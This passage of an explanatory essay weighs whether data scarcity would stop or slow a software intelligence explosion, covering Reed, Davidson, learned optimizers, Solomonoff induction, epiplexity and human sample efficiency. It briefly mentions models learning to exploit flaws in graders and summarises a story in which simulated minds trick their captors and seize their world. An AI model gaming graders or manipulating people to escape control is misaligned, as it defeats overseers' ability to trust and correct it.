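In Reed's version, the data centre takes the place of the planning office. Its AI systems, however intelligent, cannot learn from old records which ship is leaving half-empty next Tuesday. But Reed's claim is stronger than Hayek's, because Hayek's shipper already has the relevant knowledge, whereas Reed is talking about preferences that people reveal only by acting. Hayek even allows that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the scattered information to reach the same solution as the market. For Hayek, then, the planner lacks access to information, which more intelligence would not provide.

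Both versions give good reasons to think that an isolated AI could not run a business well. It's less clear that an AI has to train on this information to become superintelligent. An experienced estate agent who moves to a new city knows nothing about the houses there, but can learn about them much faster than a beginner. Similarly, an AI might be deployed without knowing any current prices and overtake the local experts within weeks.

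Hayek somewhat supports Reed, since he also remarks on how much people in any occupation have to learn after their theoretical training. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but the plan is useless after about five minutes because the other players do unexpected things. Reed predicts that something similar would happen to an AI that emerged from a year of isolated self-improvement. Still, people who are good at Twilight Imperium would probably beat Reed even if they had never met the other players.

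Herbie Bradley believes more broadly that the world is largely "unsimulatable". One reason simulators might keep failing, which Reed credits to Bradley, is that AI changes the tasks it is used for. If companies start using AI to negotiate, for example, the people on the other side will probably change how they bargain. A simulator based on last year's negotiations would then train models for a situation that no longer exists.

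The argument is plausible for markets and politics, but much less so for chess or electronic circuits. It therefore depends heavily on how much "largely" covers, and experiments that compare simulators with the real world are a better guide to that than intuition.

### Whether the argument applies to AI research

Most of Reed's essay is about fields other than coding. Reed treats coding as an exception because the work consists of text and AI companies can test their coding tools on themselves. Much of AI research has the same advantages, because automated researchers can practise on real experiments inside the data centre.

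Computer science research more generally can also be set up as practice. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark built at the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 published papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and asked AI systems to write something better in five hours without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code in 28 cases. But people had already chosen the problems and decided how to measure success, which are important parts of research.

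In a later interview with Transformer, Reed extended the argument to AI research. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and they have to coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge they need for this is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Even if every employee there wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks gathering enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

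The TSMC example doesn't count against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses a roughly fixed stock of chips. Judgement and coordination matter more, but the people who have those skills already work at the laboratory. The AI can watch them and see how the experiments it chooses turn out. Reed's argument is stronger for entirely new approaches to AI, which are rare and offer few examples to learn from.

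METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its estimate of the speedup is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

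These results make it harder to argue that a data shortage is about to stop progress in AI research. They don't show what would happen in isolation, because Anthropic had customers, data suppliers and human researchers throughout. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Reed would expect progress anyway. Even in AI research, the abilities that matter are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

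Reed's most serious challenge to automated AI research concerns its goal, which might be a learning algorithm that can pick up any job as quickly as a person. The automated researchers would have to compare candidate algorithms, and Reed doubts that they could do this without a varied set of real problems, like the one evolution had when it shaped human learning. They might choose an algorithm that learned the laboratory's test tasks very well but was poor at learning anything else.

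The laboratory could reduce this risk by training each candidate without a whole subject, such as chemistry or a particular programming language, and then measuring how quickly it learned that subject. The archive contains enough subjects to repeat this test many times. The test would not settle whether the winning candidate could also learn physical work quickly, which is one of the main disagreements between Reed and more optimistic forecasters.

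Reed says a laboratory could get real-world practice without waiting for customers by building its own factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed counts this as support for the argument, because the intelligence explosion could then go no faster than the laboratory could build factories, hire people and record them at work.

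## The argument that data shortages slow the explosion without stopping it

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, looked for data bottlenecks that could stop an intelligence explosion and came to doubt that there are any. In his report of 8 September 2026, he concedes to people like Reed that current AI needs far too much data, that laboratories have little data about most jobs, and that good data will become harder to make as AI improves. Davidson thinks these problems would slow a software intelligence explosion, but he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

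### Three phases

Davidson divides future AI progress into three phases, each with its own data problems:

1. Laboratories carry on scaling up roughly as they do now, until AI matches human researchers at AI research.
2. In a software intelligence explosion, AI gets much better at AI research inside a data centre, while its ability at other jobs may improve much more slowly.
3. Companies deploy AI broadly, and it learns thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

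The phases would overlap in practice, since laboratories would keep adding chips and companies would already be using some AI during the explosion.

Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the first phase. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. Models also have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to carry over poorly to other tasks, a laboratory might have to record its researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of their work.

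That could be slow. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. He told Transformer that the work depends on a few experts in attacking AI systems, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". Davidson's main claim is about what happens after an intelligence explosion starts, so someone who expects data shortages to postpone it by years could still agree with him.

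In Davidson's account, the explosion starts at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The two together would do much better than either alone, perhaps as if the company had ten times the research labour. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software progress would be about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2).

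AI could reach parity with people without matching them at everything. It would be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous, but Davidson expects it would still need much more data than a person to learn something new. If some parts of AI research have so little data that only an efficient learner could do them, Davidson says that people would keep doing those parts, and that without people, the AI systems would compensate with constant testing and much more thinking.

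A reader who commented on the report suspects that this would not be enough. Researchers have to keep updating their taste as the field changes, with only a few examples to learn from each time. Progress might therefore not accelerate until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do. If so, laboratories would have to solve sample efficiency during the first phase, without help from an intelligence explosion.

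### Data above the human-quality ceiling

Davidson's "human-quality ceiling" is the quality of the best data obtainable from human experts or the things they have built. An expert's careful demonstration of how to design an experiment and an environment in which AI has to recreate a complex program that people wrote are both close to the ceiling. A good undergraduate's demonstration is below it, and a superintelligence's would be above it.

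Most improvements in data so far have raised its quality towards the ceiling. Filtering removes poor material, rewriting produces more good material, and hiring experts brings the data closer still. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour for a project to record financial modelling. These methods all draw on skills that somebody already has. To go above the ceiling, AI would have to make better examples than any in its archive.

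A model could generate better training data by thinking for longer. Suppose it can design a good experiment in an hour of reasoning but not in a minute. Developers could train its successor to produce equally good designs in a minute, then give the successor an hour to produce better ones. This method is called iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the extra thinking and distillation is training the next model to do as well without it.

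Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Human experts already build environments around problems they can't solve but whose answers they can check, and a model's successful attempts at these go beyond what those experts could produce themselves. Davidson therefore expects data to keep improving, but to require more computing power.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including Davidson's own, extrapolate from past software progress. If much of that progress came from moving data closer to the ceiling, the forecasts are too fast. But data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Davidson considers plausible, the forecasts are probably only slightly too fast.

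### The paradigm tax

Nearly all current language models use a neural network design called the Transformer. Models are good at working with this design because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If automated researchers invented a replacement, no such material would exist. They might be worse at using it than the Transformer, and could even fall back below the level of human researchers.

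A new paradigm would make existing training data and environments less useful, and Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this the "paradigm tax". The tax would also apply to smaller inventions. For example, new programming languages would make old code less useful for training, and new ways of organising research would make environments built by people less relevant.

The AI systems could write up each invention and train the next model on the write-up. But a model that needs thousands of examples would not learn much from a few papers. The systems would have to generate a large and varied collection of examples showing the technique in use, which takes computing power. With current methods, purely synthetic data also often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data. A laboratory could avoid generating this data by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would miss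 some promising new ones.

People face a version of this problem too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually become much better than people at switching to new techniques. It could read everything written about a technique, and thousands of copies could practise it at once.

Davidson describes the tax in two slightly different ways. In the report's summary, nothing has been written about each new paradigm when it arrives, so the tax returns each time and slows each step by about the same amount. In the detailed argument, AI eventually learns well enough to master new techniques from little data, and the tax then disappears. The second version is more favourable to an intelligence explosion.

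### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson argues that a handicap can slow every step of an intelligence explosion without changing whether each step is faster than the one before. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half months, which is still much shorter.

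The table extends this idea with invented numbers. Without a handicap, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 70% as long as the one before.

| Step | Months with no handicap | Months if every step takes 50% longer | Months if the handicap grows by half each time | Months if every step takes two months longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| 2nd | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
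| 3rd | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| 4th | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.1 |
| Endless steps | 40 in total | 60 in total | No limit | No limit |

If a data shortage makes every step take 50% longer, the total rises from 40 months to 60, but each step still takes 70% as long as the last. So the arithmetic supports Davidson if the slowdown is the same at every step.

The result changes if the handicap grows. In the fourth column, data problems multiply the length of the first step by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by about 3.4. Each step then takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though the data never runs out completely.

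With these numbers, the steps keep getting shorter as long as the handicap grows by less than about 43% each time. That margin is large only because the example assumes strong acceleration. If each step would otherwise take 90% as long as the last, a handicap growing by just over 11% a step would end the acceleration. Forethought's 2025 report gives evidence that the steps would get shorter without a handicap, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* questions that evidence.

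In the last column, each new technique takes a fixed two months to learn. The steps keep getting shorter but never take less than two months, so AI progress speeds up without exploding. Davidson writes that the handicap makes each step harder by "roughly the same amount", which could describe this case, although the report's own example uses a percentage.

Progress could also appear to stall when it hadn't. Suppose a 50% handicap begins after the second step, when AI reaches the human-quality ceiling. The steps would take 12, 8.4, 8.8, 6.2 and 4.3 months. Because the third step takes longer than the second, an observer might reasonably conclude that the data shortage had ended the acceleration, but the later steps get shorter again.

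### What would keep the handicap constant

Davidson expects a constant handicap because AI loses the supply of better human data only once. After that, no step can use it, so its absence should make each step harder to about the same degree. But the difficulty of replacing human data could still change, because each new generation of AI needs better examples than the last.

If an AI can always produce good enough training examples for its successor by thinking ten times as long as usual, the slowdown from the data shortage might stay roughly constant. If that multiple instead doubles with each generation, to 20 and then 40, making data could use a growing share of the laboratory's chips and leave fewer for experiments. More efficient software would offset some of this by letting the same chips do more thinking.

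Checking AI's work may also get harder. A proof checker works as well on difficult proofs as on easy ones, but it can take years to find out whether a research programme was a good idea. Graders for open-ended work may need regular fixes as models learn new ways to exploit their flaws, and human experts would be less able to help once AI had surpassed them. The handicap from scarce data is therefore more likely to grow in research judgement than in mathematics or code.

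Davidson also considers a model in which the handicap disappears. In this model, data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling. Past progress would already include this growing difficulty, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests once AI passed the ceiling. Davidson finds this less likely, because getting data from people and constructing better data from scratch seem like quite different activities.

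Nobody seems to have measured how such a handicap changes from one generation of AI to the next. Davidson estimates that data problems would at most double the length of the explosion, but this is his judgement, and the argument for a constant handicap doesn't establish it.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Davidson expects that by the end of the second phase, AI will be able to learn other jobs from about as little data as a person needs. The method might be a new training algorithm, better use of synthetic data or an entirely new approach to AI.

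It might also be much better in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material it is given without further training. Davidson thinks this would probably require "neuralese", meaning that the model reasons in its internal numerical states instead of in words. The model could then build up new concepts while doing a job.

The AI would have developed any new learning algorithm mostly on digital tasks, but Davidson argues that the algorithm could still work on other kinds of tasks. Trained networks often do badly on tasks unlike those they trained on, and Davidson says people confuse the network with the algorithm that trained it. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned only chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for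 life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

Reed also appeals to evolution, but argues from it that choosing a good algorithm requires varied real problems. Human evolution shows that real problems of one kind can produce a learner that handles very different ones, but it doesn't show that virtual problems would be enough. The Transformer is a somewhat selective example too, because people remember the designs that transferred and forget those that didn't.

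Davidson replies that a laboratory could measure transfer directly, which evolution never did. The laboratory could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an awkward government computer system. It would also try a few real-world tasks and keep the algorithms that transferred best. Reed assumes that the laboratory is isolated, whereas Davidson assumes that it still has human experts and customers, so they are partly discussing different situations.

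Experiments on computer-discovered algorithms give some support to both Davidson and Reed. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a program discover a reinforcement learning rule by training many agents on 57 Atari games. The rule also worked in unfamiliar games with very different images and controls, as Davidson would predict. It became stronger when the researchers added more varied environments to the discovery process, which fits Reed's view that the choice of problems matters. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that a rule discovered only in toy environments could learn Atari games reasonably well.

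The record is more mixed for learned optimizers, programs that decide how to adjust a network during training. *Celo2* (2026) reports that an earlier one, VeLO, took 4,000 chip-months to train on Google's AI chips. VeLO still failed on networks with more than 600 million parameters (adjustable numbers). *Celo2* presents a simpler optimizer that took 4.5 hours of GPU time to train and worked on a network with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it had trained on.

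*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports a similar success with an optimizer that was trained on short classification tasks and then worked on language models. On the largest of these models, it only matched Adam, a standard human-designed optimizer, and Adam trained some parts of the network.

*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), however, cites tests in which several learned methods failed on unfamiliar kinds of problems while traditional algorithms kept working. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), an algorithm stayed fast on problems of different sizes but failed when the task required more accuracy than it had during development. An algorithm developed in a data centre could fail in the same way if real jobs were more demanding than the virtual ones in some way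 nobody had tested.

Automated researchers would probably write new algorithms themselves. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares this approach with other ways of discovering algorithms. In one experiment, the algorithms that a language model proposed did worst on the tasks used for development but best on unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this to their close resemblance to an existing human-designed algorithm. That is a good sign for transfer, but an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person may have to be much less conventional.

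These experiments make it plausible that a simple learning algorithm could transfer widely. But they all tested transfer from one set of computer tasks to another, so they don't show whether the same algorithm would learn nursing or management as quickly.

### Gathering data after the explosion

In the third phase, AI companies would go back to collecting real-world data. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. That would give more than 300 years of experience per job, far more than any person gets in a career. McIntyre says current methods can't make much use of such unstructured recordings, so learning algorithms would need to be much better than today's.

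The three hundred years of experience would also come in four-month pieces, so no recording would show a two-year construction project from beginning to end, or how a manager's decision turned out three years later. Davidson accepts that collection would be slower for highly specialised roles. If only one person does a job, AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. Transformer reports Reed's view that many small delays of this sort could add up to several years.

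Davidson is more worried that companies would refuse to share their data. A company's private knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors, and those competitors could end up using an AI trained on it. Davidson first answers that an AI company could pay the business more than it would ever have earned, for example in the AI company's shares, because the data would be worth much more when combined with advanced AI.

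Some owners might refuse anyway to keep running their businesses, and others might hold out for a better price. A footnote in the report illustrates the second problem with an imaginary sandwich industry. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company is now the scarce resource and takes $4.

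No two companies would want to sell without the third, because together they would make $1 instead of $2. If all three sold, at least one would get $3 or less and could make $4 by holding out. Everyone could gain from a joint deal that divided the $9 equally, but the companies might fail to agree on one. Davidson is unsure how realistic this is.

Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a separate version of its model that works only for the business that supplied the data. Each business would keep its advantage, although AI would learn more slowly than if companies pooled their data. Businesses would also have to trust the AI company, and employees might resist helping to train their replacements.

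Meta's attempt to record its own staff shows that employees can be a serious obstacle to collecting training data. In April 2026 the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the initiative, and that Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption.

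Later in June, Meta paused the programme because it had left sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in September. Meta didn't have to buy this data from another company or worry about helping a competitor, but the programme still had problems within months.

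This is only one case, and a company after an intelligence explosion could offer volunteers far more money and would probably have better tools for removing private information. But volunteers would often be recording their employers' secrets and customers' details, so paying them would not be enough. Davidson thinks the law would be a fairly weak barrier, since businesses already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, but expects real delays in heavily regulated industries.

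Competition makes Davidson optimistic. Once one company in an industry adopts AI, its competitors will find it hard to hold out, and Davidson guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Public hospitals, government departments and monopolies could hold out longer, because they are much less likely to lose customers to a rival that uses AI.

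## How much can be learned in principle from data already collected

Davidson expects AI to need new recordings of people at work before it can do most jobs, but Rein's thought experiment allows none. Mathematics helps somewhat here by showing limits on what any learner could get from a fixed stock of data, regardless of its intelligence or computing power.

### The best possible predictor

Solomonoff induction, the ideal but unusable method that came up in connection with Rein's argument, has a single task. Given the symbols so far in a sequence, it predicts the next one:

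1. Take every computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols. Each is a hypothesis about where the data come from.
2. Give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. One extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each symbol, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
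4. Predict the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the current weights.

If a sequence starts 01010101, the hypothesis "keep alternating" soon has much of the weight. "Print 01 four times, then only zeros" fits equally well but gets less weight because it takes a longer program.

The method makes few mistakes. Suppose a program K bits long produces the data without randomness. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so the product of the probabilities the method gave to the symbols that actually appeared can never fall below 2^(−K). The total probability given to wrong symbols over the whole sequence is therefore at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K (because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct symbol). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this result. For a 1,000-bit program the limit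 is 693, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a trillion.

If the data are partly random, no method can predict every symbol. The limit then applies to the gap between the predictions of Solomonoff induction and those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states a similar result for the number of mistakes. If the predictor that knows the probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

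This seems to support Rein's position. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-gigabyte program could describe the process that produces human writing. The limit on the total gap would then be about 5.5 billion. Over 300 trillion tokens, the average gap would be less than 0.00002 per token, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement.

But the limit covers only the total, and the errors could all concern one subject. The archive might contain a few million tokens about running one kind of chip factory, and a predictor could get all of them wrong without coming near the limit of 5.5 billion. The limit also applies only to predicting more text from the same source, not to running the factory. Two hypotheses could make the same predictions about every document in the archive but different predictions about what happens when someone opens a particular valve.

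No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, even with unlimited time. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a simplified version of a short argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a computable predictor could eventually learn every computable pattern, we could run it and build a sequence by always choosing as the next symbol whichever one it considers less likely. The sequence would be computable because the predictor is, but the predictor would never learn it, so no such predictor can exist.

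Programs can approximate Solomonoff induction, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the approximation doesn't necessarily improve at each step, so running it for longer could give a worse answer.

A result by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also limits what a "training algorithm from God" could be like. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The argument posted with Dynomight's essay suggested that a general learning algorithm might take up no more than several megabytes. By Legg's theorem, an algorithm of that size must fail on some sequences that are no more complex than it is.

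No small algorithm could be perfect for every possible world, but Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. So a small algorithm could do extremely well in our world if it happened to suit the patterns found here.

### Why a million simulated tosses don't help

The data processing inequality is a theorem about what computation can't do. Let X be the facts of interest, D the data collected about them, and Z anything computed from D, such as a trained model or a set of synthetic examples. If the computation has no other connection to X, then

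I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So Z can't reveal more about X than D does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply the theorem to AI training in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. They note that adding random numbers doesn't help, because the numbers are unrelated to X.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses. The obvious estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. The coin could still be fair, since a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times in 20 tosses about 6% of the time.

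Now someone programs a computer with a 0.7 chance of heads and simulates a million tosses. The share of heads will almost certainly be between 0.698 and 0.702. But this only measures the number in the program, so the uncertainty about the real coin is still about 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,100 tosses of the real coin.

Replacing the original tosses with simulated ones would make the estimate worse. If the real chance of heads is 0.7, an estimate from 20 real tosses is typically off by about 0.10. An estimate from 20 tosses simulated with that first estimate is typically off by about 0.14, because the simulation adds random error of its own.

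Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in a language model they trained to judge other models' replies. The judge had to work out from each conversation what the user wanted. They repeatedly retrained it on its own earlier judgements, and each time it accepted fewer replies. Eventually it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies hadn't changed.

For Rein's isolated laboratory, the inequality means that no amount of synthetic data can add information about the outside world that the archive lacks. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens may have learned only a small part of what they reveal. A better learner could find nothing more in the 20 coin tosses, since the number of heads already captures everything they reveal about the bias.

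A cleverer learner could also use data about other things. If the archive showed that nearly all coins are close to fair, the learner would guess much closer to 0.5 than to 0.7. An archive with no mention of a particular factory machine might still contain a lot about similar machines.

### Chess and learners with limited computing power

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and practised against itself until it was better than any human player. The synthetic games were useful, which at first seems to contradict the data processing inequality.

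The two are compatible because the rules determine the best moves in every position. A player with unlimited computing power could work them all out at once and would learn nothing from practice. But the 20 tosses in the coin example don't determine the coin's bias, so no amount of thinking will reveal it.

Real learners have limited computing power, and the usual mathematics of information ignores this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes it into account. Consider all the programs that can predict some data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

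|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the "epiplexity" of the data. It measures how much structure a learner with that much time can find, while the second term measures what still looks random to that learner.

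Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

The models quickly learned to predict the output of rule 15, which had little structure to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, because they could not distinguish its output from randomness. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. The three programs are almost equally short and take the same computing power to run, so a laboratory can use the same amount of computing power to generate synthetic data that teaches a model a lot, almost nothing, or nothing it can distinguish from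 noise.

In a further experiment with rule 54, models with enough computing power suddenly did better by applying the simple rule step by step. The measured structure then fell sharply, because these models no longer needed the elaborate shortcuts that weaker models had learned. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited computing power would need only the page of rules, while AlphaZero needed megabytes of learned knowledge.

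*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) relates this research to science. Processing data adds no information in the traditional sense, but it can reveal structure that a limited observer could not otherwise use.

A laboratory might get more out of the data it already has by rearranging it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and one with the final board position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that had to do this learned more structure. They later did equally well on chess puzzles and were clearly better than the other models at judging which side was ahead.

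Finzi and colleagues add that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the task at hand. They also calculate that the size of the dataset limits how much structure a model can extract once computing power is plentiful. But the calculation relies on trends from current neural networks, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that extracts more.

### "That Alien Message" and "thinkism"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, is optimistic about how much a great intelligence could learn from little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The message stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, and another follows every ten years. People work out that each message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. By the third picture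 they have a good theory of how the objects move.

The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens, and the people conclude that they live in a simulation on an alien computer. The people take control of the aliens' world after half a billion years of their own time, which is three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using observations efficiently. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even within that limit, 33 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify any person on Earth. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity within three frames.

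Thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it's true, and Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still seem more likely than Einstein's at that point. The two theories predict practically the same fall, so the video would give little reason to prefer either, though perhaps one could be preferred because it's simpler. Very precise clocks can distinguish them, because in Einstein's theory a clock runs slightly slower nearer the ground. A system trained on the archive would have a much easier task than one watching the apple, since the archive already includes these clock measurements.

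The people in the story also have far more contact with the outside world than Rein's condition would allow. They get new pictures for decades, and later they read the aliens' physics papers, use their internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that arrived by post.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is much more sceptical. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, also from 2008, he gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, or design a working fusion reactor in a day from past experiments. He also thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, he says, but people have to check them against real cells, which grow no faster than before.

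Kelly is surely right that many experiments take a long time, but asserts, without showing it, that the answers aren't in the existing literature. Old data sometimes contains more than anyone has noticed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured, then predicted the shapes of a great many proteins that nobody had measured. Kelly could reply that those measurements took biologists decades.

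Kelly accepts that machines could become smarter than people and expects them to speed up science, but rejects the idea that discoveries would follow instantly. So Kelly and Rein could both be right if a superintelligence emerged from existing data but then had to wait years for experiments on ageing.

### What is derivable, underdetermined or still in the future

The things a superintelligence might need to know fall into three groups, according to what the existing data say about them.

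| | Answers that fit the existing data | What would settle the question | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | One | Computation | The best move in a chess position; how a new training algorithm scores on stored tests |
| Underdetermined | Several | A measurement, or asking someone who knows | The bias of the coin; the quirks of a factory machine |
| Not yet happened | None is settled yet | Waiting | Next year's prices; customers' reactions to a product that doesn't exist |

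An answer can be derivable from existing data but still out of reach. The final row of rule 30 follows from the first row, but the models that Finzi and colleagues trained could not learn to predict it. It can also be hard to tell whether an answer is derivable or underdetermined. Kelly thinks the cause of ageing is underdetermined, but a better learner might find that existing experiments already point to a single answer.

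Most of what AI needs to become superintelligent at AI research seems to be derivable from data already collected. Training a model on stored data is a computation, so the code and data determine the result, just as the rules of chess determine which moves are good. The main constraint is therefore chips. Reed's worry still applies to one important question, which is how quickly a new algorithm would learn a job that nobody has recorded.

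The lack of data about future events is a smaller obstacle to superintelligence in nearly every field than it may seem. Human experts don't know next year's prices either, and a superintelligence only has to outperform them.

Underdetermined questions are more of a problem, though only some of them give human experts an advantage. If the cause of ageing really is underdetermined, doctors don't know it either. The factory machine is different, because its operators know its quirks and may never have written them down. Premise 2 of Rein's argument is therefore most likely to fail because of things that experts know but that can't be inferred from the archive. An experienced nurse knows many things that no textbook mentions, and we can't determine mathematically how many of them a good enough learner could work out from textbooks, patient records and videos.

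## What human learning shows about how little data can suffice

People become nurses, lawyers and physicists after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from a better way of learning, and whether it would work on stored data alone.

### How large the gap is

Dwarkesh estimates that a person hears and reads 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. The leading models train on between tens of trillions and hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. These ratios count each token as a word. A word is about 1.3 tokens, but that makes little difference at this scale.

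Small models also need far more text than children do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a child hears about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. It compares this with Pythia-160m, a small language model whose score on a grammar test rose from chance to 74% over about 300 billion tokens of training. That is around 2,300 times as many words as the child hears.

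The gap extends beyond language. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the previous 16 years of moving around in the world count as training, Dwarkesh estimates that the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

These comparisons may exaggerate the human advantage, because people and models differ in what they start with and what they see. A fairer test is to train a model on what one child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports such a test, using transcripts of videos of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and of the world improved less than in models trained on synthetic text. Unlike the models, which had only the words, the children could also see what the words referred to. Recordings of this kind also tend to miss much of what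 a child hears, as *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own data.

### Evolution and the senses

Dwarkesh argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained model, in reply to the suggestion that evolution did most of the training before birth. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model, but even 3 gigabytes is an overestimate. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If compressed text carries about 4 bits per token, that is the information in 1.5 billion tokens, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

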